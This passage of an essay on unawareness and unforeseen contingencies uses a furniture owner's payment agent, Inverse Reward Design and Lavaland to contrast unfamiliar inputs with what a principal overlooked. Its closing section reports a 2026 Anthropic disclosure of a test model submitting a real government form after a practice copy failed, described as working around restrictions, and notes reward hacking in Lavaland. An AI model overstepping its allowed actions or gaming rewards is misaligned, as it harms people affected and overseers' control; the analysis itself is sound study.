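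In 1989 John Geanakoplos tried to keep the model and drop only negative introspection, using the story of a scientist who runs a routine experiment. In state *a* the ozone layer is disintegrating and an odd result tells her so, so *P*(*a*) = {*a*}. In state *b* the ozone layer is intact and the routine result tells her nothing, so *P*(*b*) = {*a*, *b*}. Here *K*({*a*}) = {*a*}, so {*b*} is the event that she doesn't know {*a*}. She never knows {*b*}, so at *b* she doesn't know that she doesn't know {*a*}. Hence *U*({*a*}) = {*b*}, and at *b* she is unaware that the ozone layer might be disintegrating, as the story requires.

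The trouble appears when we apply the definition again, to the event that she is unaware, which is {*b*}. She never knows {*b*}, and since this is true in every state, she always knows that she doesn't know it, so *U*({*b*}) is empty. At *b*, then, she is unaware of the disintegrating ozone but aware of the possibility that she is unaware of it. Also, at *b* she is supposed never to have thought of *a*, yet the model lists *a* among the states she considers possible.

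Dekel and his co-authors showed that no repair of this sort can work. They do not fix a definition of unawareness, but allow any operator *U* that meets three conditions:

$$U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K(\neg K(E))$$

$$K(U(E)) = \varnothing$$

$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$$

The top line, which they call plausibility, states that someone unaware of an event doesn't know it and doesn't know that she doesn't. The middle line, KU introspection, states that she never knows that she is unaware of that particular event, though she may well know that there is something she has missed. The bottom line, AU introspection, states that if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. The proof takes one line:

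$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega)$$

By AU introspection, if she is unaware of an event *E*, she is also unaware of *U*(*E*), the event that she is unaware of *E*. Plausibility, applied to *U*(*E*), then implies that she does not know ¬*K*(*U*(*E*)). By KU introspection *K*(*U*(*E*)) is empty, so ¬*K*(*U*(*E*)) is Ω, the event that is true in every state. Therefore, in any state where she is unaware of something, she does not know Ω. But the standard model assumes that people know whatever is true in every state, which makes ¬*K*(Ω) empty, so she is never unaware of anything.

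One could drop that assumption and require only that people know the obvious truths about whatever they are aware of, such as "if the order was split, it was split". This hardly helps, because anyone unaware of one thing would then be unaware of everything and know nothing. In such a model, if the owner had overlooked split orders, she wouldn't know that she owned a furniture company.

Dekel and colleagues trace this to the standard model's use of states as both the analyst's descriptions of how the world might be and the person's own. If she has overlooked something, her descriptions should lack a detail that the analyst's contain.

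### Spaces with richer and poorer vocabularies

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) builds that difference into the model by replacing the single set of states with a family of separate spaces, ordered by how much each can express. Two questions about the owner's invoices illustrate this: whether an invoice exceeds 5,000 euros, and whether it belongs to a larger order. The richest space has four states, one for each pair of answers. Two poorer spaces have two states each; one space covers only the question about size, and the other covers only the question about the larger order. The poorest space has a single state and covers neither question. A projection leads from each richer space to each poorer one by deleting the answers that the poorer space cannot express.

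The analyst describes the real world, where the invoices arrive, in the richest space. But the states that the owner considers possible all lie in the space that has only the question about size. "This invoice belongs to a larger order" is neither true nor false there, because that space lacks the question. So the owner doesn't know whether it is true, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know, because even the thought "I don't know whether this belongs to a larger order" uses words that her space lacks. Modica and Rustichini's definition therefore correctly counts her as unaware of the question, and Heifetz and colleagues prove that the definition meets all three conditions that caused the trouble.

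Their model also shows where the impossibility proof fails. The proof's last step relied on everybody knowing the event that is true in every state. In the layered model, the corresponding event for the question of larger orders covers only the spaces that contain the question, and a person knows that event exactly when she is aware of the question. The proof then shows only the trivial result that the owner is unaware of larger orders wherever she is unaware of them.

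Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, think that the standard model was abandoned too soon. They point out that some states are in a model only to represent what a person believes, and that nobody has argued that the three conditions must hold in those states as well. They construct a model with three states in which the conditions hold at the real state and the person is still unaware of something. But they also prove a new impossibility result, whose assumptions need to hold at only one state. Suppose that anyone aware of "not *p*" is aware of *p*, and that anyone aware of "*p* and *q*" is aware of both *p* and *q*. Let Ω be the set of all states. Any event *E* is the same set as "*E* and Ω", so a person who is aware of *E* is aware of Ω. Ω is the negation of the empty event, so she is aware of the empty event too. The empty event is the same set as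 "the empty event and *F*" for any event *F*, so she is aware of every event.

Fritz and Lederman respond that being "aware" of something can mean attending to it, having the concepts to think of it, or being able to process it. They argue that in two of these senses, a person can be aware of a conjunction without being aware of its parts, so the proof fails. Their example of inattention is the police inspector in the Sherlock Holmes story, who had all the concepts he needed but had not noticed that the dog did nothing in the night. The owner likewise had the concepts needed to think of split orders but was not attending to them, so an agent cannot infer from her twenty years in the furniture trade that she had them in mind.

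Modica and Rustichini's definition has a flaw that matters for grants. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, describes an investor who is sure that he knows a firm is profitable, although the firm is committing fraud and losing money. He doesn't know that it is profitable, because it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he thinks he does. So the definition counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he has thought about it at length. It would also count an owner as unaware if she wrongly felt certain that her timber merchant sends one invoice per order. But she considered the matter and got it wrong, which is closer to dismissing the possibility than to overlooking it. Holliday therefore treats awareness as separate from knowledge, and allows that the investor may be overconfident partly because he has never thought of the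 type of fraud the firm is committing.

### An improbable input and a missing distinction

This apparatus isn't needed to describe how the caterer's bill was unusual. A photograph is a grid of pixels, and the space of inputs contains every possible grid. A detector may give the Georgian bill a very low probability or classify it as something the training process could not have produced, but either way it evaluates a point that was already in that space.

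In the owner's picture, each oak invoice was an invoice for less than 5,000 euros from a supplier she knew, which is about as probable as anything in her business. Her picture did not distinguish an invoice for a whole purchase from an invoice for part of one. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) compares this kind of gap with the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, people know all the relevant possibilities and can assign probabilities to them. Under ambiguity, they know the possibilities but struggle to assign probabilities. Under unawareness, their picture lacks some of the possibilities, and adjusting the probabilities cannot supply them.

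In their survey, Dekel and colleagues describe an investor who can put money into Haiti, where she will lose 100 if there is a revolution and gain 10 if there is not. She thinks only about whether it will rain. Her state "rain" contains two states, one with a revolution and one without, so investing has no single payoff in it. Modica, Rustichini and Jean-Marc Tallon proposed that she implicitly assumes there will be no revolution and counts the payoff as 10, much as Fuller's professor acts as if the floor were there. Dekel and colleagues find this proposal natural but point out that in some settings such an investor behaves exactly like one who gave revolution zero probability. Her choices in those settings would not show whether she had overlooked the revolution or dismissed it.

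The contrast with unfamiliar inputs is less sharp for a machine-learning model than for an ideal detector, because a classifier can also lack a distinction. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, for example, could hardly tell dogs from cats. But a developer can look for that gap by giving the network pictures of dogs, whereas somebody has to think of split orders before anyone can look for the gap in the owner's understanding.

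### How finely to describe what happened

Any situation counts as foreseen if it is described broadly enough, and as unforeseen if it is described narrowly enough. On the day of the grant, the owner certainly expected the agent to receive invoices of less than 5,000 euros from suppliers she knew, so in that sense she foresaw the timber invoices. But nobody could have foreseen six invoices of 4,900 euros for one load of oak on that date with those reference numbers.

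The legal philosopher Michael Moore made this objection to legal rules that hold people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen. The same harm fits many descriptions, some of which anybody could have foreseen and some of which nobody could, and the idea of foreseeability gives a judge no way to choose between them. The problem also arises in contract cases. In 1951 a family sold its business to the West Los Angeles Institute for Cancer Research, under an arrangement modelled on others that the tax authorities had accepted. The authorities rejected the tax treatment, and the family sued to get the property back. Everyone who signs a tax-driven contract foresees, in a broad sense, that the tax authorities might disagree. But in 1966 a federal appeals court refused to conclude that the family had taken on the risk of such a ruling merely because it was "in a sense, foreseeable".

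Holliday's model represents the levels directly. A possibility may leave things open, for instance by specifying one player's move in a game but not the other's, and more detailed possibilities refine it. A person is aware of an event if she can divide every possibility she has in mind into a version in which the event happens and a version in which it doesn't. When the owner imagined a timber invoice for 4,900 euros, she did not divide that possibility into an invoice for a whole purchase and an invoice for part of one.

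Awareness of something general does not automatically bring awareness of its particular cases, or the other way round. Someone can be aware of fraud without being aware of a sophisticated variety of it. Holliday gives an example of the opposite direction from game theory. Every Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, is also a correlated equilibrium, but a student can think about Nash equilibria without having the concept of a correlated equilibrium. Likewise, the owner may remember that the timber merchant once billed a delivery in two parts because the lorry was too small, and still not have considered the general point that her limit applied to invoices and not to purchases.

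We therefore have to choose a level of description, and a sensible choice is the broadest one that separates cases the owner would want the agent to treat differently. "An invoice for less than 5,000 euros" is too broad, because it covers both a box of hinges and a sixth of the oak. "A purchase of more than 5,000 euros, billed in parts" separates them. Adding that there were six parts, or that the wood was oak, would not change what she wants the agent to do. At this level of description she had not foreseen the situation, even if she had foreseen some things about it.

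This rule depends on her reasons. If she buys upholstery fabric for 3,000 euros every month from the same mill, she spends 36,000 euros a year there. Whether that counts as one large purchase or twelve small ones depends on whether she set the limit to control single mistakes or her total commitment to a supplier, and she may never have decided.

Researchers who detect unusual inputs also find that the facts alone don't determine the right level of description. Whether a bed in a kitchen is an anomaly depends on whether the task is to classify rooms or objects, and recording prices differently changed which purchases looked rare. But a developer may choose whichever features make a detector useful and then measure how well it does, while a description of the owner's foresight has to fit what she was trying to achieve, even if another description would be more convenient for the software.

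### Whether undescribed situations need to matter

One could try to avoid descriptions and consider only outcomes. In an example from the survey, a person choosing a route to work doesn't think about most of what could delay her, such as roadworks or ambulances. This doesn't matter as long as she has a good estimate of how long each route takes.

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, use this intuition to challenge economists who had explained incomplete contracts by the cost of describing, or even foreseeing, everything that might happen. They argue that this cost need not prevent people from making the best possible contract, provided that they can attach probabilities to their possible future payoffs, even if they cannot foresee what will cause those payoffs. The parties agree in advance on a procedure that gives each of them a reason to report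 truthfully, after an event, what happened. If the procedure works, the contract does not have to describe the event beforehand.

If the argument carried over to grants, the owner's failure to think of split orders would be harmless, since she could plan for the money without planning for the causes. But the argument rests on demanding conditions. The parties must be able to commit not to renegotiate or, if they can renegotiate, they must be averse to risk. According to Anderlini and colleagues, the procedure also needs a court with broad discretion, and communication between the court and the parties that goes well beyond anything seen in practice. Dekel and colleagues report that Maskin and Tirole themselves suggest that people who are not perfectly rational may not understand so complicated a procedure and so could not use it.

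The owner's case fails at the condition about payoffs. She gave the grant on the basis of her estimate that the agent's worst unreviewed mistake would cost her 5,000 euros, but the oak put 29,400 euros at stake. Her forecast was wrong because it contained the same tacit assumption as the grant, that one invoice is one purchase. The commuter can estimate her travel time because she has driven the route many times, and those trips already reflect the causes she never thinks about. The owner had no such record, because nobody had paid her invoices without review before. The objection would have more force in a firm with a long record of delegated payments, where an owner might reasonably cap total losses and worry less about their causes.

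A person who cannot forecast her payoffs can still prepare for having missed something. David Kreps, whose work the survey discusses, proposed that a person reveals a suspicion of this kind by wanting to keep her options open. In his model, she values a set of options *m* as

$$V(m) = \sum_{\theta} \max_{b \in m} U(b, \theta)$$

where *b* is an option, each θ is a circumstance that she cannot yet describe, and *U*(*b*, θ) is how well the option would serve her in it (here *U* means usefulness and not unawareness). She will learn θ before she has to choose. Suppose that there are two such circumstances. Paying an invoice at once is worth 10 in one and −100 in the other, while holding it for a day is worth 8 and −2. If she commits herself to paying, the total is −90, and if she commits herself to holding, it is 6. If she leaves both options open, it is 10 − 2 = 8. If she could already foresee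 everything, she could write down the right response to each circumstance now, and keeping the options open would be worth nothing extra.

A weakness of Kreps's model is that several different lists of hidden circumstances can explain the same choices. An observer can tell that the owner wants flexibility, but not how many surprises she expects or what kind. A standing grant also gives up some flexibility, since the agent pays before the owner learns the circumstances. She accepts this because the grant saves her hours, and she can recover some flexibility by keeping the right to cancel or by having the agent hold certain payments for a day.

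### Whose foresight, and on which day

Whether something was foreseen depends on whose foresight is meant. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, the owner of a firm knows that there may be a lawsuit but has never thought of an invention that could raise the firm's value, while a possible buyer has thought of the invention but not of the lawsuit. In Schipper's version, the shares are worth 100 dollars each, the lawsuit would lower that by 20, and the invention would raise it by 20. At a price of 100, the owner expects to give up shares worth 100 or 80, and the buyer expects to receive shares worth 100 or 120, so both are pleased with the deal.

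An AI agent usually involves at least three such people or groups. The company that developed the payment software may have learned from other customers that staff split orders to stay under a limit, and may have added a setting that sums all invoices from one supplier. The owner, who deploys the software, never opened that page of the settings. Her workshop manager, who uses it every day, knew about the oak because he ordered it. Only the owner failed to foresee the split order, but her failure is the one that matters for the grant, because she gave it and it rests on her assumptions. The developer's foresight protects her only if somebody tells her about the setting or the developer switches it on by default.

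In an organization, it can be harder to tell whose foresight counts. Suppose the bookkeeper drafted the grant of permission, thought of split orders, and left them out because he considered them his own responsibility. The owner then signed it without considering them. Although the bookkeeper foresaw the situation, the owner's foresight counts because the permission was hers to give. If she had left him free to decide how the agent should handle payments, his foresight would count instead.

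Whether a situation is unforeseen also depends on the date. Dekel and colleagues remark that a doctor fifty years earlier was unaware of AIDS, meaning that she did not foresee such a disease. Nobody would fault her diagnoses by later knowledge. Similarly, the owner overlooked split orders on the day she gave the grant, but she became aware of them when she found the six payments on her bank statement. If she then leaves the grant unchanged for another year, the next split order will not be unforeseen. Her silence will mean either that she thinks it too unlikely to happen again or that she doesn't mind. An agent that remembers the first occasion has some reason to believe she doesn't mind, though an owner who meant to change the rule and forgot would look the same.

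An agent cannot find out what its principal has overlooked by asking her for a list, because she may know that she has missed something but, by KU introspection, cannot know what. Asking her about possibilities one at a time changes the answers. Once the agent asks about split orders, she is considering them, and she has to rely on memory to say whether she had considered them when she gave the grant. What she wrote and did at the time is better evidence, but an agent will often have seen only the wording of the grant.

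## How each kind of novelty occurs without the other

There is little evidence of what a principal had considered when she granted authority. An input's unfamiliarity to the model is easier to measure, though imperfectly, so it would help if that measurement also showed what the principal had overlooked. Four invoices sent to the furniture company show how well unfamiliarity to the model indicates that the principal did not foresee an input.

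### Four invoices

| | The owner had considered it | The owner had not considered it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the model | An electricity bill for 640 euros | A varnish invoice for 4,200 euros, on a day when paying it breaches a loan condition |
| Unfamiliar to the model | A file in a home-made format, from a supplier she had announced | A handwritten Georgian bill that directs the money to a bailiff |

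The agent pays the electricity bill, which is new in neither sense. The model's training data presumably contained many like it, and the owner had this sort of payment in mind when she wrote the grant.

In February the owner tells the agent that a hinge-maker in Portugal will start to supply brass fittings, and that it may pay his invoices of about 900 euros a month. The hinge-maker bills with a program his nephew wrote, which produces a file with invented abbreviations and a total in two parts. The training data contained nothing like it. As with the caterer's first bill, the agent has permission to pay but might misread the amount. It can check its reading against the delivery note and the 900 euros she mentioned, or ask the hinge-maker for a printed copy. Asking the owner whether it may pay would help less, because she knows the supplier and would say yes, and the agent might still send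 the wrong sum.

Two years ago the company borrowed 3 million euros to build a new workshop. The loan contract requires the company to hold at least 250,000 euros in its account at the end of every month. Otherwise the bank may demand the whole loan back at once. On 31 March the account holds 253,000 euros, and a varnish invoice for 4,200 euros is due, from a supplier the agent pays every month. The invoice is correct and has a standard layout. Paying it leaves 248,800 euros in the account.

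The owner knew about the loan condition because she had signed the contract. But the account held more than 600,000 euros when she wrote the grant, and it did not occur to her that a small payment could matter to the bank. So she had not foreseen a payment that takes the account below the bank's minimum, and that is the description of the payment that matters for her grant. This payment puts 600 times her limit at risk. Paying on 1 April instead would cost her at most a late fee.

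With the oak, the agent could at least have added up six invoices and seen a large purchase. Here the request is entirely routine, and only its consequences are unprecedented. A supplier's invoice has no information about the customer's loan. Even if the agent also has the loan contract and the bank balance, each document is of a common type, and models read plenty of text about loan conditions during training.

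The fourth invoice comes after the next trade fair, when the caterer in Tbilisi sends another handwritten bill for 310 euros. This one has a stamp and a note in the margin that a court has frozen his business and customers must pay into a bailiff's account. The script is unfamiliar to the model, and the owner never considered paying anyone other than the supplier himself, so the agent needs to get a translation and ask her. An alarm for unusual inputs would hold this bill, but if she learns only that the document looks odd, she may recognize the caterer and the amount and approve it. She would then have sent money to a stranger's account without knowing that the payee had changed. A fraudster who had copied the caterer's handwriting would get the same approval.

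An alarm for unfamiliar inputs is easy to overrate because most invoices, like the electricity bill, are both familiar and expected. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 invoices are of this kind, 12 are unfamiliar but expected, like the hinge-maker's, 6 are familiar but unforeseen, like the varnish invoice, and 2 are both unfamiliar and unforeseen, like the caterer's second bill. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would agree with the owner's foresight on 982 invoices, or 98 percent. But it would miss 6 of the 8 invoices she had not foreseen, and 12 of its 14 alarms would be for invoices she expected.

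### One invoice and two owners

No refinement of the detector in the example would help with the 6 misses, as a comparison between two companies shows. It was already perfect at its own task.

Suppose a competitor uses the same payment software and model. Her grant has the same wording, her company has the same loan on the same terms, and on 31 March her account also holds 253,000 euros. The varnish supplier sends her the same invoice, and the software removes the customer's name before the model reads the input, so the two agents receive identical inputs. But the competitor thought of the loan condition when she wrote her grant. She arranged for the bank to top up the account from her savings whenever the balance falls short, and was content for the agent to keep paying. Unlike the owner's agent, hers should pay the invoice today.

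Let *s*(*x*, 𝒟) be any score that a program computes from the input *x* and the training data 𝒟, and suppose that the program raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Let *F* be 1 for a person who had not foreseen what paying the invoice would do, and 0 for a person who had. Then

$$F_{\text{owner}}(x) = 1, \qquad F_{\text{competitor}}(x) = 0$$

but *s*(*x*, 𝒟) is a single number, because the invoice, the model and the training data are the same in both companies. If it lies above τ, the alarm interrupts the competitor about something she had settled. If it lies below τ, the owner's payment goes through. Either way the alarm is wrong for one of them.

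The argument applies whether the program computes the score from a density, a ratio of two densities, a classifier's uncertainty or a distance between internal representations, and it would apply even if the computation were flawless. More training data would not help either, since a model trained on more invoices will score this one as even more ordinary.

Nor would it help to let chance decide. If the program holds the invoice with probability *q*, it goes wrong for the owner with probability 1 − *q* and for the competitor with probability *q*, and these always add up to 1. More generally, if a share *p* of all the people who receive this invoice had overlooked the loan condition, the average rate of error is

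$$p(1 - q) + (1 - p)q$$

which cannot fall below the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. If 70 percent had overlooked it, the best policy is to hold the invoice for everyone and be wrong 30 percent of the time. Such a policy would be tolerable if it affected only this invoice. But a program that relies on the score cannot hold a run-of-the-mill invoice without holding every invoice that looks at least as unusual. If the varnish invoice ranks in the middle, the owner gets 500 questions for every 1,000 invoices.

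The same thing happens with one owner on two different days. The agent can pay the varnish supplier right away on 12 March, when the account holds 400,000 euros, but it should wait on 31 March, even though the invoice and its score could be identical on both days.

### What the owner's records can add

One objection is that the training data or the context may record what the owner wants. The competitor might have written to her accountant that the bank tops up the account and that nobody needs to worry about the minimum. If a developer fine-tunes the competitor's copy of the model on her correspondence, or if the agent can read that message when the invoice arrives, the two companies no longer give the program the same information. The argument as stated then fails, because it assumes that they do.

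The objection is right that context can bring the two kinds of novelty closer together. When the owner announced the hinge-maker, her message recorded her foresight and also made an invoice from Portugal less surprising to the model. But a score of unfamiliarity is a poor way to use such records. Suppose another owner has written to her accountant that the account must never fall below 250,000 euros. Her message and the competitor's both make the subject of the bank's minimum more predictable to a model that has read them, yet one owner wants the agent to pay and the other forbids it. To tell them apart, a program has to interpret the messages as evidence of what each woman wants, which is a different task from measuring how unusual something is.

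Ordinary training data also records a good deal about what people generally want. For example, most borrowers do not want their bank to recall a loan over a can of varnish. A capable model that can see the contract, the balance and the invoice may well notice the breach, and may guess that the owner overlooked it. The two-owners argument does not rule this out, because it shows only that the input's unfamiliarity would not prompt the agent to look. General knowledge about borrowers is the same for both companies, so a guess based on it would still be wrong for the competitor, though the only result would be one unnecessary question.

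Records can also be missing. Suppose the competitor made her arrangement with the bank by telephone and wrote nothing down. If *x* now stands for everything the agent can read, *x* is again the same at both companies, although one woman had considered the loan condition and the other had not. No agent could tell the two cases apart without asking, however well it reasons. Fuller records make such pairs rarer, provided the records date from before the grant.

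### When the two notions coincide

Sometimes a single gap makes a situation both unfamiliar to the machine and unforeseen by the person. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes such a case. An engineer called Alice builds a robot called Rob, which she expects to meet grass lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward function, a rule that gives each stretch of ground a number so that Rob can choose the route with the highest total. Her rule favours reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. After she deploys Rob, it comes to a field of lava, which her rule does not mention.

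Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, interpreted in light of the environment she was designing for, and not as the definition of what she wants. They compare this with how people understand ordinary speech. Someone who hears that "some of the apples are red" usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

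To make this precise, they describe a route ξ by its features φ(ξ), such as the number of dirt cells and grass cells it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights *w*, one for each feature, and the reward for a route is the weighted sum *w*ᵀφ(ξ). Alice writes the weights *w̃*, called the proxy reward, while the weights that express what she really wants are *w*\*. The environment she had in mind is *M̃*. The central assumption is that she is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in *M̃*:

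$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right)$$

Here π is Alice's model of which routes the robot will take under the proxy, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. The robot knows *w̃* and has to infer *w*\*, so it turns the formula around with Bayes' rule:

$$P(w = w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde{Z}(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})\, d\tilde{w}$$

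φ̃ stands for the average features of the routes that a proxy produces in *M̃*. The prior *P*(*w*) is how plausible the weights *w* were before the robot saw what Alice wrote. *Z̃*(*w*) adds up how well every proxy she could have written would have done according to *w*. It stops the robot from favouring weights that rate all behaviour highly.

No route in *M̃* crosses lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for every proxy that Alice might have written. The weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero in both the formula's numerator and *Z̃*(*w*), and affects neither. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's belief about lava is the same after reading Alice's reward as before, whether she left lava out or gave it some number.

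Uncertainty helps only if the robot plans with it in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that maximizes its expected reward behaves as if the average weights were certain. They instead draw a sample of weights {*w*ᵢ} from the posterior and have the robot assume the worst of them at every step:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_t \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(s_t)$$

where *s*ₜ is the cell the robot occupies at time *t*. Suppose that each dirt cell costs 1 and the sampled weights for lava are −20, −1 and +15. The short route crosses three dirt cells and one of lava, and the detour crosses eight dirt cells. The average weight for lava is −2, so a robot that plans with averages values the short route at −5 and the detour at −8, and drives into the lava. A robot that assumes the worst values the short route at −23 and takes the detour.

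### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with target, grass, dirt and lava cells. The map Alice had in mind was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The map the robot then had to cross was 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. They counted the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and compared their method with a robot that took the written reward literally. There were four conditions:

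- Side effects: the robot has a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, but Alice's map gives her no reason to choose one lava weight over another.
- Reward hacking: two sensors each report the terrain and always agree on Alice's map. On the new map, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- Raw observations: nobody has built an indicator for lava. Each cell gives the robot 50 numbers, and Alice fits a linear rule to 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass, with rewards of 1, 0.1 and −0.2.
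- Classifier features: Alice builds a classifier that labels each cell as target, dirt or grass, and attaches the same rewards to the labels.

With side effects and reward hacking, the new method avoided the trap reliably, whereas the literal robot often didn't. It did about as well with raw observations, although no one had told the robot that lava existed. Every method had much more trouble with classifier features. A classifier with three labels must give lava one of them, just as the classifier of cats and dogs labels an airplane a dog, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell as the target. The labels hide the uncertainty, and the method cannot easily recover it.

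These are small simulated worlds, and the experiment does not measure one drawback of worst-case planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. In the example above, it would take the detour even if the strange cell were worth 15. They suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

Worst-case planning also depends on which outcome counts as zero. If the robot gives its starting position a value of zero under every candidate reward, it tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. If it instead gives zero to its average behaviour on Alice's map, it tries to act as it would have acted there. The second choice worked best in Lavaland, and the researchers attribute this to the similarity of the two maps. An agent that pays invoices would face the same choice between doing nothing and doing what it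 usually does, which on 31 March is to pay.

### The assumption behind the overlap

In Lavaland, the environment in which Alice developed the robot contains no lava, and she did not think of lava either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can therefore describe their method both as handling what a designer forgot and as detecting a shift in the distribution of inputs. The two are the same in their set-up because one person chose the training environment, considered nothing beyond it, and wrote the instructions.

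The assumption can be stated with two sets. Let *T* contain the types of situation in the training data, and let *C* contain the types of situation that the principal considered when she gave her instructions, both described finely enough to separate cases that she would want handled differently. The two kinds of novelty coincide if

$$T = C$$

Either half of this equation is useful by itself. If *T* ⊆ *C*, she considered everything in the training data, so everything unforeseen is also unfamiliar, and an alarm for unfamiliar inputs catches everything unforeseen. If *C* ⊆ *T*, the training data cover everything she considered, so everything unfamiliar is also unforeseen, and the alarm never goes off for something she had considered.

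Neither half holds for the furniture company. The model's training data contain accounts of companies that broke their loan conditions, but the owner never connected these with her grant. She had considered invoices from the hinge-maker, but their format does not appear in the data. The first half is far from true for any agent that runs on a large language model, because developers train the model on a vast amount of text that no individual principal has ever thought about. Both halves are much closer to true for a robot that learned only from a map its owner drew.

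In the side-effects condition, the robot has a working indicator for lava, but the map on which Alice based her reward had no lava. If the robot also had a camera that its manufacturer had trained on photographs of volcanoes, lava would be familiar to it, but Alice would still not have thought about lava.

The formula uses *M̃*, the environment the designer had in mind, which need not match what the model was trained on, so it does not require *T* = *C*. For the owner, *M̃* would be a world in which each invoice is for a whole purchase and the account is always well above the bank's minimum. In that world, a limit on invoices and a limit on purchases lead to the same payments, just as the two sensors in the reward-hacking condition always report the same terrain. An agent that reasoned this way would treat both limits as possible readings of her grant and would hesitate when the oak arrived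 in six parts. It would also hesitate over the varnish, because in that world a purpose that includes protecting the loan leads to the same payments as one that ignores it.

Rob receives *M̃* as part of the problem, but a payment agent would have to infer how the owner pictured her business from a one-line grant. It would also need a suitable list of candidate purposes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method cannot work well unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. If the robot represented terrain only by its colour values, for example, probably none of its candidate rewards would express what Alice wants. Similarly, an agent that never considers bank balances as a reason for a spending limit will not become uncertain about the loan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their model treats the designer's errors as independent, which is optimistic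 for people who repeatedly leave out the same kinds of things.

Later work asks the human for more guidance when the robot meets something new. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, criticises the original method and a successor that also asks the human questions, because both learn from a single training environment and cannot adapt to features that appear only after deployment. His robot collects a batch of the environments it meets in use, then shows the human several candidate reward functions and asks which produces the best behaviour in each environment. It updates its beliefs with the answers and carries the updated beliefs over to the next batch.

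The robot asks the question it expects to yield the most information, and it plans cautiously until it has learned enough. It values each cell at either the worst reward in its sample or the average reward minus a penalty for disagreement within the sample. Liampas reports that the method learned more accurately and efficiently than its predecessors and adapted quickly to new features, though the tests used grids of 12 by 12 cells.

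The procedure keeps *T* and *C* together by enlarging both at once. The robot learns from each new environment, and the human has to consider that environment in order to answer. From the robot's first encounter with a new feature until the end of the batch, only the cautious planner protects the human. The method also relies on people being able to judge behaviour in a small grid by looking at it. A business owner who reviewed a month of payments this way might not notice how one of them had affected her loan.

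### A practice form and a real one

In one case from 2026, an AI agent took a routine step that its principal did not intend. On 9 October the AI developer Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on its Claude models. One of the report's four categories is Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as "minimal".

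In one test, the evaluators asked an unreleased research model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Search Engine Journal's summary of the report. The model then went to the real website, as Mint also recounts, and submitted the real form there.

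Anthropic did not name the agency. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) links the case to a State Department official's confirmation that an Anthropic model under test had submitted 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed. The link is plausible but inferred from two separate disclosures.

The people who set up the test were the model's principal here. They supplied a practice copy, so they had presumably considered the risk that a model might send a real form and thought the copy removed it. This relied on the copy being available, or on the model stopping if it was not. If they thought of neither condition, they were making a tacit assumption, much like the owner's belief that one invoice means one purchase. But Anthropic calls the actions "unintended", which is weaker than "unforeseen", because an evaluator may foresee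 that a model could use the real site without intending it to.

It is harder to establish whether the act looked ordinary to the model. The strongest evidence is that a practice copy of a form must resemble the original to be useful, so the page on the real site probably looked much like the one the evaluators had asked the model to complete. Web pages that fail to load are also common. A detector of unusual inputs would have been unlikely to flag the real form but not the copy. These are inferences from the circumstances, not measurements of how unusual the page was for that model.

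Anthropic's own explanation also suggests that this was more than an innocent mix-up. It describes most of the behaviour in the report as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. If that applies here, the model may have noticed that the practice copy was gone and the site was real, and carried on to complete the task. The input would still have been familiar, but the situation as a whole would not have looked ordinary to the model.

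The model's stated reasons cannot settle this. A Russian account of the disclosure, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), quotes Anthropic's warning that a model's explanations are not a reliable guide to its motives. The case therefore supports the claim that a familiar-looking page can lead to an action the principal did not intend, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the model saw nothing out of the ordinary. It also does not show how common the behaviour is. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to find rare behaviour.

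In another incident from the same report, evaluators told Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to complete a form but stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The evaluators had foreseen submission and forbidden it. The failure came from the model's mistake about how the website worked, so more foresight or a clearer instruction would not have prevented it.

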